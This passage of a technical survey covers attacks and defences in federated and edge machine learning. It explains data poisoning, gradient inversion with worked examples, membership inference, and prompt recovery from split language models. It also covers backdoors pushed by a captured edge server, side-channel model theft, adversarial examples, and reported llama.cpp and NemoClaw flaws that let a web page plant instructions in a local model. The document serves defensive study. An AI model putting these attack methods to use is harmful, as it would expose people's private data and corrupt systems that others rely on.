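One device with mislabeled data did no measurable harm, although the devices in this test had similar data. An attacker who can send a crafted update, however, needs only one camera to ruin a plain average. Norm bounding would still limit that camera's influence to a fiftieth of the result. Norm bounding protects very small groups less well. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning worked against it when 10 percent of the devices were malicious, which is a single device in a group of ten.

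The share of malicious devices can also be much higher on some edge servers than across the whole network. Suppose a million devices are divided among 20,000 edge servers, with 50 devices each, and 0.1 percent of all devices are malicious. If the malicious devices are spread at random, about 95 percent of the servers have none, but roughly 980 have at least one. On those servers, at least 2 percent of the devices are malicious.

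Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to keep control of a bank's or hospital's systems for long, because these institutions are bound by contracts and use professionally maintained software. They also found that poisoned data from a small share of customers or patients had no effect when 50 institutions trained a model together. The argument about contracts applies to a hospital's own edge server. The result for 50 institutions is less relevant to a group of four hospitals, where an attacker who got into one would control a quarter of the participants.

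A city's cameras have one owner, who can keep a list of them and update their software, but they hang in the street and probably come from the same manufacturer. XCPE's malware came from the manufacturer and infected telehealth devices and digital signs as well as TV boxes. If a manufacturer did the same to a city's cameras, all 50 could be malicious at once, and no aggregation rule would help.

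## What do updates reveal about the devices' data?

Each device computes its update from its own examples, so the server that receives the update can sometimes work backward to those examples. Anyone who breaks into the server can sometimes do the same.

### How a gradient exposes its input

Many neural networks contain layers that compute

$$y = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ a table of weights and $b$ a list of biases, one for each output. Let $c_j$ be the rate at which the loss changes with output $y_j$. For a single example, the gradients for row $j$ of the weights and for the matching bias are

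$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j} = c_j\,x \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = c_j$$

The weight gradient is therefore a multiple of the input, and the bias gradient is the multiplier. If $x = (3, 1)$ and the bias gradient is 0.2, the row of the weight gradient is $(0.6, 0.2)$. The server divides this row by 0.2 and gets the exact input, $(3, 1)$. This works whenever the bias gradient isn't zero, and the server doesn't need the label or any information about the rest of the network.

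Devices usually train on several examples at once, which combines the examples' gradients. Suppose the batch also contains $x' = (1, 5)$, with a bias gradient of 0.3. The two examples' gradients add up to $(0.9, 1.7)$ for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the first by the second gives $(1.8, 3.4)$, a weighted average of the two inputs that matches neither. If the second example's bias gradient were −0.1 instead, the division would give $(5, -3)$, which doesn't lie between the two inputs.

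The server can sometimes undo the mixing. Many layers pass their outputs through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. An example that produces a negative value at a neuron contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch produces a positive value at a neuron, the division recovers that example exactly.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use recovered examples to separate mixed gradients. Suppose one neuron responds only to $(3, 1)$, while another responds to both examples and has the mixed gradients above. The server recovers $(3, 1)$ from the first neuron, then uses its own copy of the model to compute the gradient that example would produce with each possible label. A match with the observed gradient identifies the label and confirms that the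 example is real. The server then subtracts the example's contribution from the second neuron's gradients, leaving $(0.3, 1.5)$ and 0.3. Dividing the first by the second gives $(1, 5)$. Each recovered example can expose others in the same way.

In one test, a server that only observed the gradients of a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons tried to recover training examples from batches of 128. It recovered 95 percent of the examples from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 48 percent from a set of phone motion-sensor readings, and only 2 percent from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Unusual examples were the easiest to recover because they activate neurons that few others do. At a street intersection, the easiest frame to recover might be the one showing an accident.

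The attack works only on models whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it receives the whole input. Image models usually start with a different kind of layer, but small models for sensor readings or patient records often start with a fully connected one. The tests covered only a single training step on a network whose parameters were still random, although the paper's abstract describes the network as trained.

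### Gradient inversion by optimization

For other networks, the attacker can search for an input that would have produced the observed gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method, called gradient inversion, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and compares that with the device's gradient $g^*$. It then adjusts the noise to reduce the difference:

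$$\min_{x,\,y} \; d\bigl(\nabla L(x, y),\; g^*\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the guessed label and $d$ is a measure of distance. This is much like ordinary training, except that the attacker adjusts the input instead of the model's parameters. After thousands of steps, the noise may turn into the device's photograph.

The first demonstrations used small, simple networks. Later attacks favored smooth reconstructions, since neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, or searched only among images that an image generator could produce. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the basic method has otherwise hardly changed.

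### Inversion under realistic training

Early tests mostly gave the attacker the gradient of a single training step. In federated averaging, a device takes many steps and sends only the total change in its parameters. The attacker knows the starting parameters but never sees the ones the device uses to compute its later gradients.

Du, Hu and colleagues measured the effect in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024). They scored each reconstruction by how different it looked from the original, and considered images scoring above 0.1 nearly unrecognizable.

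| Local steps | Score for 4 images (CIFAR-10) | Score for 8 images (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

Eight steps is very few, since a device that goes through 600 examples five times in batches of ten takes 300. Du and colleagues also found that inversion worked only early in training, and only for small images in batches of fewer than about 30. Even fairly good reconstructions lost details. For example, the attack could recover the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

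Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker better conditions, with one image, one training step and a known label. Of the five modern image classifiers they tested, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognizable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Three object detectors, the kind of model a traffic camera might use, revealed nothing under normal training. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but the result agrees with independent work. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) had already concluded that earlier studies probably exaggerated the risk.

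These results are reassuring for large image models but less so for other systems. Valadi and colleagues used a single target image in each test and excluded attackers who have an image generator trained on similar data. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble those they found vulnerable.

Training for several local steps does not always protect the data either. When a device repeatedly trains on one example, each step adds $cx$ to the weight row and $c$ to the bias, for some number $c$. If two steps have bias gradients of 0.2 and 0.1, the weight gradients sum to $(0.9, 0.3)$ and the bias gradients to 0.3, and dividing the first sum by the second still gives $(3, 1)$. This may help explain why *SPEAR++* (2025), an attack that exploits the structure of such layers, reportedly still works under federated averaging.

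Sending only an adapter instead of an update to the whole model doesn't rule out inversion either. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested adapter updates from devices that each held 16 images and took two to eight training steps. More steps generally made the images harder to reconstruct, but they improved the results of one attack that used an image generator.

Uncertainty about the risk has already affected a project in Sweden, where two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to the hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded in 2023 that the model's parameters might contain sensitive information an attacker could reconstruct, and the project was not extended, Valadi and colleagues report. The model used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results for images don't show that the regulator was wrong.

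### Servers that alter the model

The attacks so far assume a server that follows the procedure and only studies what it receives. A malicious server can also change the model it sends out, so that the devices' updates reveal more.

For example, the server can give a group of neurons identical weights that measure an image's brightness, but different biases so that each responds above a different brightness level. An image of medium brightness activates only the neurons with low thresholds. The difference between two neighboring neurons' gradients then comes only from images whose brightness lies between their thresholds. If there is just one such image, the server can recover it by dividing the difference in the weight gradients by the difference in the bias gradients.

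Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also altered the biases, so that some neurons responded to few examples and others to many. The table shows the share of ImageNet examples their attack recovered in one step when the server had no data of its own.

| Examples in the batch | Server only observes | Server alters the biases |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 95% | 100% |
| 300 | 12% | 98% |
| 600 | 2% | 59% |

Altering the model leaves traces that devices can look for. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) had each device compare the model it received with the last one it had trained. The device checked for improbable patterns in the weights, sudden jumps in the loss on its own data, and unusually small gradients. These checks caught all four recent attacks they tested in all 22 setups.

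In 19 setups, fewer than 1 percent of the legitimate models set off a false alarm. The other three had rates of 7, 24 and 34 percent, all in groups of ten devices, which is a typical size for an edge server. A camera that refused a third of legitimate models would contribute much less to training. The main tests left out attacks in the first round, when a device has no earlier model to compare with. *Hear No Evil* (2025), which proposes checking the parameters before training begins, argues that such attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems if devices use suitable checks. That seems right for phones, but a cheap sensor may not have the memory or computing power to run the checks.

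### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker may learn enough from this without reconstructing any data. In the Swedish project, knowing that someone's record was included would reveal that the person had been treated for heart failure.

The attack works because models usually fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.6 for patients who were not in the training data. If its loss on one person's record is only 0.05, that record was probably in the training data. An edge server can learn more by comparing the model before and after a device trains it, because a sharp fall in the loss on that record suggests the device trained on it.

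Another participating device can also carry out the attack. *Enhancing Privacy via Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Grube and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a malicious device adjusts its update to increase the model's loss on the target record. If another device holds that record, its training lowers the loss again in the next round. The attacker receives every new model, so it can check for this drop. Related attacks infer general properties of a device's data, such as whether most of a hospital's patients are elderly.

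Large batches and many local steps don't prevent membership inference, because the attacker already has a record and only needs to test whether it was in the training data. *A Survey: Towards Privacy and Security in Mobile Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of defense: making the model fit individual examples less closely, training a smaller model to imitate it, and differential privacy.

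### Recovering inputs from divided models

In split learning, and when a device and a server share the work of inference, the device sends the output of its last layer instead of an update. The server can try to invert this too. It searches for an input $x$ whose output from the device's part of the model, $f(x)$, matches the values $h$ that it received:

$$\min_{x} \; \| f(x) - h \|^2$$

If a device runs the first part of a model and sends the resulting values to a server, the server may be able to reconstruct the input from them. This is often easier than reconstructing data from an update, because each set of values comes from a single input. The server needs to know the device's part of the model, and it does if the operator split a publicly available model.

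Language models are especially exposed if the model is split between device and server right after its first operation, which replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers from a table. A server with the same table can look up each list and read the prompt. Later layers mix information from different tokens, which makes the text harder to recover. As *RAC* (2026) explains, the device sends intermediate values for every token in a prompt while the model processes it, so the server can try to recover the whole text.

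In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) developed an attack called ActInv that searches for a matching prompt in this way. It reconstructed prompts accurately even when the device added random noise or removed some values. Some layers leaked much more than others. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier work on images, reconstruction became considerably harder as the device ran more layers.

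This weakens the main argument for accepting slower answers from a divided language model, which is that the typed text stays on the device. Dividing the model at a better layer would help, but running more layers on the device requires more powerful hardware.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so the devices can hide the individual ones. In secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

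Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 7. A and B agree on 20, A and C on −45, and B and C on 31:

| Device | Update | Mask | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 − 45 = −25 | −23 |
| B | 3 | −20 + 31 = 11 | 14 |
| C | 7 | 45 − 31 = 14 | 21 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives the masked values −23, 14 and 21, from which it can learn only the sum of the updates, 12. Real systems draw the random numbers from a fixed range and wrap results that pass the end back to the start, like a clock, so that every masked value is equally likely.

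If C loses its connection, the masks no longer cancel, and the server gets $-23 + 14 = -9$ instead of 5. In practical protocols, each device therefore splits its secrets into pieces and gives those pieces to the other devices in advance. If enough devices remain, they can supply the pieces needed to remove the missing device's mask. The protocol must also prevent a server from falsely reporting that a device dropped out so that it can unmask an update that did arrive.

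Small groups get less protection. If device A is working with the server, they can subtract A's update from the sum and learn that B and C together sent 10. With only two devices, they would learn the other device's update exactly.

The sum can also leak examples. If ten devices each take one step on eight examples, the sum of their gradients is equivalent to the gradient of a batch of 80. That is within the range of batch sizes where Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered nearly all the ImageNet examples from a suitable network. The server wouldn't know which device an example came from, but a recognizable face could still identify someone. With 10,000 devices, the batch would be far too large for this attack.

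A malicious server can also try to get around the masks. Carletti and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the server gives each device a differently modified model so that it can still tell the devices' contributions apart in the sum. Secure aggregation also doesn't prevent membership inference, because the finished model still fits its training examples unusually well.

Wainakh and colleagues point out that when edge servers sit between the devices and the cloud, only the lowest level of servers receives updates from single devices, while the cloud receives averages. This protects the devices from the cloud, but they must still trust the edge server or use secure aggregation within their group.

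### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result, including from the finished model. It requires the training procedure to produce almost the same range of results whether or not a particular device takes part. Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ only in one device's data. A random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

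$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy, and $\delta$ allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a device took part. With $\delta = 0$, the result can raise the attacker's confidence to at most the level shown here:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio of probabilities, $e^\varepsilon$ | Attacker's maximum confidence |
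|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A system can satisfy the definition of differential privacy and still protect people very little. Each training round reveals more about the devices' data, so the total $\varepsilon$ grows.

To meet the definition, the server first shortens long updates, as in norm bounding, so that no device can change the sum by more than a set amount. It then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. If the server is not trusted, each device can add noise to its update before sending it. This requires much more noise in total, because the noise must hide each update on its own.

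The cost in accuracy depends heavily on the number of devices. Suppose every device sends +1 for one parameter and the limit is 1.5 in either direction. For $\varepsilon = 1$, a standard method (noise from the Laplace distribution) produces these typical errors in the average:

| Devices | Server adds the noise | Each device adds its own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
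| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

When ten devices each add their own noise, the error is larger than the correct answer. If each device adds only a share of the noise and secure aggregation hides the individual updates, the error can be nearly as small as when a trusted server adds the noise, without the devices having to trust the server.

A real model is much harder to protect because every parameter needs noise. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the usual method adds noise to each parameter of the summed updates, with a standard deviation roughly four times the maximum update length. With a million parameters, the noise in the average is about 400 times as long as the longest permitted update if there are ten devices, and about 0.4 percent as long if there are a million. Some of the noise averages out over many rounds, but this protection suits a keyboard model trained on many phones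 far better than a model trained on ten cameras at an edge server.

An operator can protect single examples instead of whole devices, which needs less noise but gives a weaker guarantee. Wainakh and colleagues say that adding noise to updates usually reduces accuracy substantially. Part of that loss is unavoidable when devices have very different data. If only one camera in town has recorded snow, the model cannot learn much about snow from it without revealing that the camera took part in training.

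### Aggregation in a trusted execution environment

The server can also combine updates inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the rest of the machine should not be able to read or alter. The processor signs a description of the program running inside. Each device checks the signature and the description, then encrypts its update so that only that program can decrypt it. The program combines the updates and releases only the new model.

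The server's operator never sees the individual updates, but the program has access to them, so it can apply the median, Krum or any other filter. The program can also add the noise for differential privacy, so the smaller errors in the table are possible without trusting the operator. Without that noise, the released model is still vulnerable to membership inference.

Trusted execution environments require devices to trust the processor's manufacturer and the program's developers. Attackers have broken some of these environments, which is a particular concern for a server in an unguarded roadside cabinet. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) points out that every edge server also needs suitable hardware.

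### Hiding updates or filtering them

Secure aggregation interferes with the defenses against poisoning. In the earlier example of nine updates of +1 and one of −19, the median removes the attacker's influence, but with secure aggregation the server receives only the sum, −10. That sum may be a sign of an attack, but the server can't use it to identify the device responsible. If the server discards every such round, the attacker can stop training by sending a similar update each time.

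As a partial solution, each device can prove that its hidden update obeys a rule. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a number lies between −1.5 and 1.5 without revealing the number, which would rule out −19. This check amounts to norm bounding, but the proofs take a lot of computation. In 2020, Wainakh and colleagues considered them unsuitable for large systems, but more practical for the small groups at edge servers.

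Another option is to hide updates within groups and filter the groups' averages. If 50 devices form five groups of ten, the cloud can compare five averages and exclude a suspicious one. Wainakh and colleagues suggest that the cloud then notify the group's edge server, which can run checks that need more computation on its own devices' updates. Smaller groups make it easier to isolate an attacker, but they also reveal more about each device. To check individual updates, the edge server must also be able to see them.

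*TIERSECAGG* is a protocol designed for systems with edge servers. Each device reduces its update to a vote for every parameter, +1 to raise it and −1 to lower it. This already limits attackers, because the −19 counts as a single vote and loses nine to one. The protocol then has two levels:

1. Each device splits its vote into random-looking shares and distributes them among the devices in its group. Together they compute the majority, and the edge server learns which side won but not the count or any device's vote.
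2. Each edge server gives its result a weight and adds a mask. The masks cancel across the edge servers, as they did for the three devices. It splits the masked result into shares for the other edge servers, which forward them to the cloud. The cloud recovers only the weighted total and uses its sign to update the model.

The shares contain enough redundancy to replace any that are missing and correct some that are altered. The cloud can also detect an edge server that distributes inconsistent shares. The basic protocol needs at least five edge servers to correct for a single malicious one.

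The protocol from Joo and colleagues can limit the damage from a false result that an edge server shares correctly, but it cannot detect one. If five equal edge servers should all vote +1 and one sends a false vote, the total is still +3. If the correct vote is three to two, one false vote can reverse it. A malicious device's false vote also counts like any other, so the protocol limits the effect of poisoned updates without filtering them out. Its privacy guarantee assumes that an edge server may try to learn about its devices but follows the protocol with them.

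Joo and colleagues simulated ten edge servers with three devices each, using motion-sensor data from phones. Without an attack, accuracy was 91.6 percent. When three edge servers reversed their results, it fell only to 90.1 percent, partly because few votes were close. Close votes are probably more common when devices hold very different data. When three edge servers sent inconsistent shares, one more than the protocol could handle, the cloud rejected every round and accuracy was 18.9 percent. Joo and colleagues propose identifying and excluding such servers, but they didn't include that step in this test.

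Voting discards the size of each change, which can reduce accuracy even without an attack. With six edge servers and five devices per server, the protocol reached 89.2 percent accuracy on the motion data, compared with 93.6 percent for federated averaging. On handwritten digits, it was slightly more accurate than federated averaging.

The protection also adds traffic, which can cancel the saving from voting. An unprotected vote takes one bit per parameter. In a group of ten, the default version has each device send nine shares to the others and two more values to the edge server, at about four bits each. That makes 44 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of an ordinary uncompressed update, not counting the messages that prepare each round. Another version sends less data by generating the shares from secrets that the devices exchange in advance, but its privacy depends on attackers being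 unable to break the random-number generator.

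## What can an attacker do with a captured device or edge server?

All of a group's updates and models pass through its edge server. An attacker who captures that server can search the updates for private data, report a false average to the cloud, and send the devices any model. An attacker who captures a device has less power over the other devices, but can copy the model they all run.

### A captured edge server

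In the earlier example of five equal edge servers with ten cameras each, one server's report of −9 moved the cloud's average from +1 to −1. A captured server can get the same result with a less extreme report by overstating how many examples it has. If every group has 1,000 examples and the captured server claims 4,000, its weight in the average rises from a fifth to a half, and a report of −3 is enough.

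The attacker has even more control over the ten local cameras. The server can send them a backdoored model that ignores trucks with a certain sticker, while reporting the correct average to the cloud. The backdoor doesn't have to survive averaging or later training by honest devices, because the server can send it again after every round.

The cloud can compare the five models it receives. A −9 stands out among four reports of +1, and the median would discard it. Tavallaie and colleagues' filter would give less weight to a model that is far from the previous shared one. But five models are a very small sample, and servers in different places should report different models. A captured server can therefore keep pushing the shared model in one direction if it stays within the normal spread. The cloud also cannot tell from a model whether it is really the average of ten cameras' updates.

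Alqattan and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, a method that repairs neurons a backdoor may have affected, greatly reduced the success of backdoors. The cloud can apply it to the shared model before sending it out. But an attacker who has captured an edge server receives the model after this cleaning and can put a backdoor back in.

The cloud could sign its model so that cameras reject altered copies. But in hierarchical averaging, the edge server computes most of the models a camera receives, nine out of ten if there are ten edge aggregations for every cloud aggregation. An operator could let cameras train on the edge server's averages but use only cloud-signed models to detect pedestrians.

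Research on poisoning often ignores the possibility of a malicious server. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), for example, considers malicious devices but assumes an honest server. Alqattan and colleagues tested captured edge servers but assumed that the cloud had never been compromised.

### Checking the server's sum

Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, propose a way for devices to check that the server added up their updates correctly. A simplified version with three devices shows the idea. The devices share a secret multiplier, 7, which the server doesn't know. Each device also has a secret number for this round, and all three know that these numbers add up to 10. Along with its update, each device sends a tag:

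| Device | Update | Secret number | Tag (7 × update + secret number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 53 |
| Sum | 12 | 10 | 94 |

The server returns the two sums, 12 and 94, and every device can check that $7 \times 12 + 10 = 94$. To pass off 13 as the sum, the server would need a tag of 101, which it can't calculate without the secrets. In this version, one captured camera would reveal the multiplier. The real protocol avoids that by giving each device its own private key and publishing a matching key that anyone can use to check the combined signature.

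For a model with a million parameters, signing an update took a device 2.8 seconds and checking the signature took 10 milliseconds. The signatures add about 3 kilobytes to an update of roughly 4 megabytes. But Bottoni and colleagues measured these times on a machine with 32 virtual processors, so a camera would probably take much longer to sign. The protocol also requires rounded numbers. Rounding to four decimal places did no harm, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on a CIFAR image collection from 79 percent to 10 percent.

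This check works for sums and averages. A server that filters updates with the median or Krum needs a more complicated proof. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), several servers run the filter on encrypted updates and check one another's work. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its share of the result. An operator with one server at each site would have to use servers elsewhere, which adds traffic and delay.

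Such checks help little if the attacker also controls a device. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that verification becomes infeasible when a server colludes with some participants, because they can present a forged result as a legitimate update. An attacker who holds the edge server and one of its cameras can therefore add almost anything to the sum and sign it properly.

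### Four kinds of attacker

Oesch and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker who target the device itself, roughly in order of the access each needs. The examples in the last column apply their profiles to a street camera.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Choose inputs and observe the normal outputs | Hold up pictures and watch how the traffic light reacts |
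| Software control | Control an app, a driver or the operating system | Install malware using a weak password |
| Device capture | Read storage, use debugging connections, measure power use and cause simple faults | Take the camera off its pole |
| Laboratory access | Open the chip and probe its circuits | Send the camera's processor to a specialist laboratory |

The order isn't strict, because an attacker can cause some hardware faults from software alone, and holding a device doesn't automatically give control of its trusted execution environment. Oesch and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a system is secure to state the attacker's budget, including the number of queries, measurements and captured devices.

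### How attackers copy a model

The easiest way to steal a model is to copy its file. If the device stores the model's parameters unencrypted, an attacker may need only control of the device's software or a debugging connection. Some phone software converts models into a compact form that can make predictions but can't compute gradients, so a thief has to reconstruct the original from machine code. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* lists an attack of this type that achieved 99 percent recovery on 18 models.

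Encrypting the model file makes theft harder, but the device must decrypt the parameters to use them, and an attacker may then be able to read them from memory. An attacker who holds the device can also briefly disturb its power supply, which may make the processor skip a security check and expose the device's firmware, its built-in software.

When these methods fail, an attacker can try side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its duration, power use or radio emissions. A processor's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles. A parameter stored in 8 bits has only 256 possible values, so an attacker who knows the inputs can predict the power pattern for each value and see which best fits the measurements. A single measurement is usually too noisy, but averaging 10,000 measurements reduces random noise by a factor of 100.

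Timing can reveal a model's structure as well. One attack described in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* identified the structure from how long each operation took on a phone's graphics chip. It succeeded every time under fixed software settings, and 97.2 percent of the time when the software hid the operations' names. Another attack used the timing of shared memory to make model extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as blind guessing.

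In ordinary federated learning, an attacker may not need physical access, because controlling the software on one device is enough to copy the shared model.

### From a stolen copy to adversarial examples

A copy of the model helps an attacker design adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model give a wrong answer. Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter. The attacker computes how it changes with each pixel instead, and moves every pixel a small step, $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases the loss:

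$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L\bigr)$$

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. In one image the total is 1. Lowering each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raising each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02 reduces the total by $10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 2$, to −1, so the detector misses the pedestrian. People would hardly notice the change, because each pixel differs by only 2 percent of the brightness range.

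An attacker can do this privately on one stolen copy. The result should fool every camera that runs the same model, and it may also fool different models trained for the same task. Oesch and colleagues consider this a central danger of edge devices, because losing one device weakens all the others.

Training at the edge doesn't seem to make a model easier to fool. In tests by Alqattan and colleagues, most attacks on finished models raised error rates to between 80 and 100 percent, whether training had been central or federated. But an attacker can obtain an edge model more easily. That advantage is limited, since *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* lists an attack on phone apps that succeeded 99 percent of the time with 77 queries and no stolen copy. It is harder for an attacker to query a street camera that never shows its outputs to passersby.

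The usual defense is adversarial training, which adds altered images with correct labels to the training data. In the system with one level of edge servers, it reduced the average error under attack to 6.7 percent on handwritten digits, but only to 43.9 percent on CIFAR-10. It also made the CIFAR-10 model worse on unaltered images.

About a third of the attack papers reviewed in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* concern adversarial examples, but none of the 44 defense papers do. This is partly because the review searched only for work on models running on devices, which excluded general defenses such as adversarial training. However, a small device may not have the capacity to use all of these defenses.

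### Signed software and attestation

A device with authenticated boot and updates checks the owner's digital signature before it runs any software or model, and refuses old versions with known flaws. This stops an attacker from installing an unapproved model, but an approved model may still contain a backdoor. Federated learning makes approval harder because the model changes every round.

Remote attestation lets an owner check a device from a distance. The device's hardware computes a fingerprint of the installed software and signs it. The owner's server sends the model, or the key to decrypt it, only if the fingerprint is right. The fingerprint has to come from trusted hardware, because malware could otherwise report the expected one. Even a genuine fingerprint covers only a single moment and doesn't prove that later predictions used the approved model. It may also leave out the graphics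 chip that does most of the computation.

### The limits of trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment can hide a model from the device's operating system, but on edge devices it usually has little memory, so most designs protect only part of the model. DarkneTZ (2020) hides selected layers, which reduces the risk of membership inference but leaves the other layers exposed.

Deciding which layers to hide is hard because many private models start as public ones. The TEESlice paper showed that an attacker can use the public original to get around partial protection. TEESlice therefore separates the public and private parts before training. Slalom sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary chip and checks the answers inside the protected area. This can reveal tampering and keep the inputs private, but it still exposes the weights to the ordinary chip.

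CLKSCREW and Plundervolt broke two trusted execution environments, Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX, by misusing the processor's power controls to cause errors. These results apply to particular chips, but Oesch and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume such an environment will protect a captured device.

### Masking and changing the weights

Masking protects against power measurements by splitting each sensitive number into random parts. To multiply a weight of 12 by 3, a chip might split the 12 into 57 and −45, multiply each part by 3 to get 171 and −135, and add the results to get 36. Next time it might use 8 and 4. The chip's power use then depends on random numbers, so averaging many measurements no longer reveals the 12.

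Masking must cover every step, including memory transfers, and this adds a lot of overhead. Oesch and colleagues cite one study in which masked neural network designs had an area-delay product (the chip's area multiplied by its computing time) 4.7 to 5.4 times that of unmasked designs. Doubling the area and taking 2.5 times as long, for example, would give a factor of 5. Few makers of cheap cameras are likely to accept that. Shuffling the order of the operations adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from side channels.

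Oesch and colleagues also discuss changing the stored weights regularly without changing the model's answers. In a network with ReLU functions, doubling one weight and halving the next has no effect on the result:

$$4 \times \operatorname{ReLU}(3x) = 2 \times \operatorname{ReLU}(6x)$$

A device could choose new multipliers each time it starts, which would make it harder to average measurements taken on different days. The method does not protect against adversarial examples, because the model still gives the same answers. It also complicates attestation, because the fingerprint of the weights changes whenever the multipliers do.

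### Different models on different devices

If all 50 cameras run the same model, one theft exposes all of them. If the operator instead uses five models, each on ten cameras, one captured camera gives the attacker an exact copy of the model on ten cameras. Capturing three cameras at random would expose about half of the 50 cameras on average, and capturing five would expose 69 percent.

The true benefit is probably smaller, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others trained independently. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether such diversity protects a group of devices. They propose testing this by stealing one or more models, building attacks from them, and measuring how well those attacks work on devices the attacker has not seen.

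Using different models also conflicts with federated averaging, which depends on giving every device the same model. Each camera could fine-tune its copy afterward, but closely related models would probably share many weaknesses. Different models don't help if the cameras share a password or a software flaw.

An operator who discovers a theft can cancel the device's keys and stop its updates, but can't get the stolen weights back. Automatic countermeasures can also create risks. If a heart monitor shuts down whenever it detects tampering, an attacker can disable it by triggering the tamper detector.

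### Real cases

In the 2021 Verkada breach, hackers reached 150,000 cameras through ordinary security failures, without attacking a model. They also obtained customers' physical addresses. Running the AI on the cameras offered no protection, because the live footage was still accessible through the company's network.

A newer case concerns llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on phones and private computers. Ollama, LM Studio and many other products are built on it. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe ten vulnerabilities that they found for the security company Cyera and presented at the DEF CON conference in August 2026.

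The two attacks Tokarev and Itach explain in detail exploit the same kind of mistake, in which one part of the program releases the memory that holds the model or its working data while another part is still using it. An attacker who fills that memory with chosen data at the right moment can influence what the program does next. In an Android demonstration, they used this to run code with the app's privileges. Against the server version, they got their data into the right place about once in 100 attempts but didn't complete a takeover. A remote attack on the server also requires an optional setting that unloads idle models to be turned on.

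The server has no authentication by default, so anyone who can reach it over the network may be able to send requests. Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws in July 2025, and five of the ten remained unpatched on June 1, 2026. The flaws vary in severity, and OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) rates one as medium, at 6.3 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker must already be able to write to the folder where the server saves its state.

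A model file can also carry an attack on the program that loads it. *Security Advisory* (2026), published in May, describes separate flaws in the way llama.cpp reads these files. A specially made file could make the program read outside its allotted memory or use up the available memory. Downloading a model from a stranger can therefore be risky even if the model gives good answers.

In late November, ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) listed a new critical flaw in the llama.cpp server that handles work sent from other machines. An attacker without a password could crash the server or run code on it. The flaw affects versions before build b12658, and ThreatRoundup found no public exploit.

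Two other cases involve the model more directly. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a Windows setup of Nvidia's NemoClaw software exposed an unprotected interface to Ollama, which a malicious web page could use to plant lasting instructions in a local model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in a GPU's memory reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

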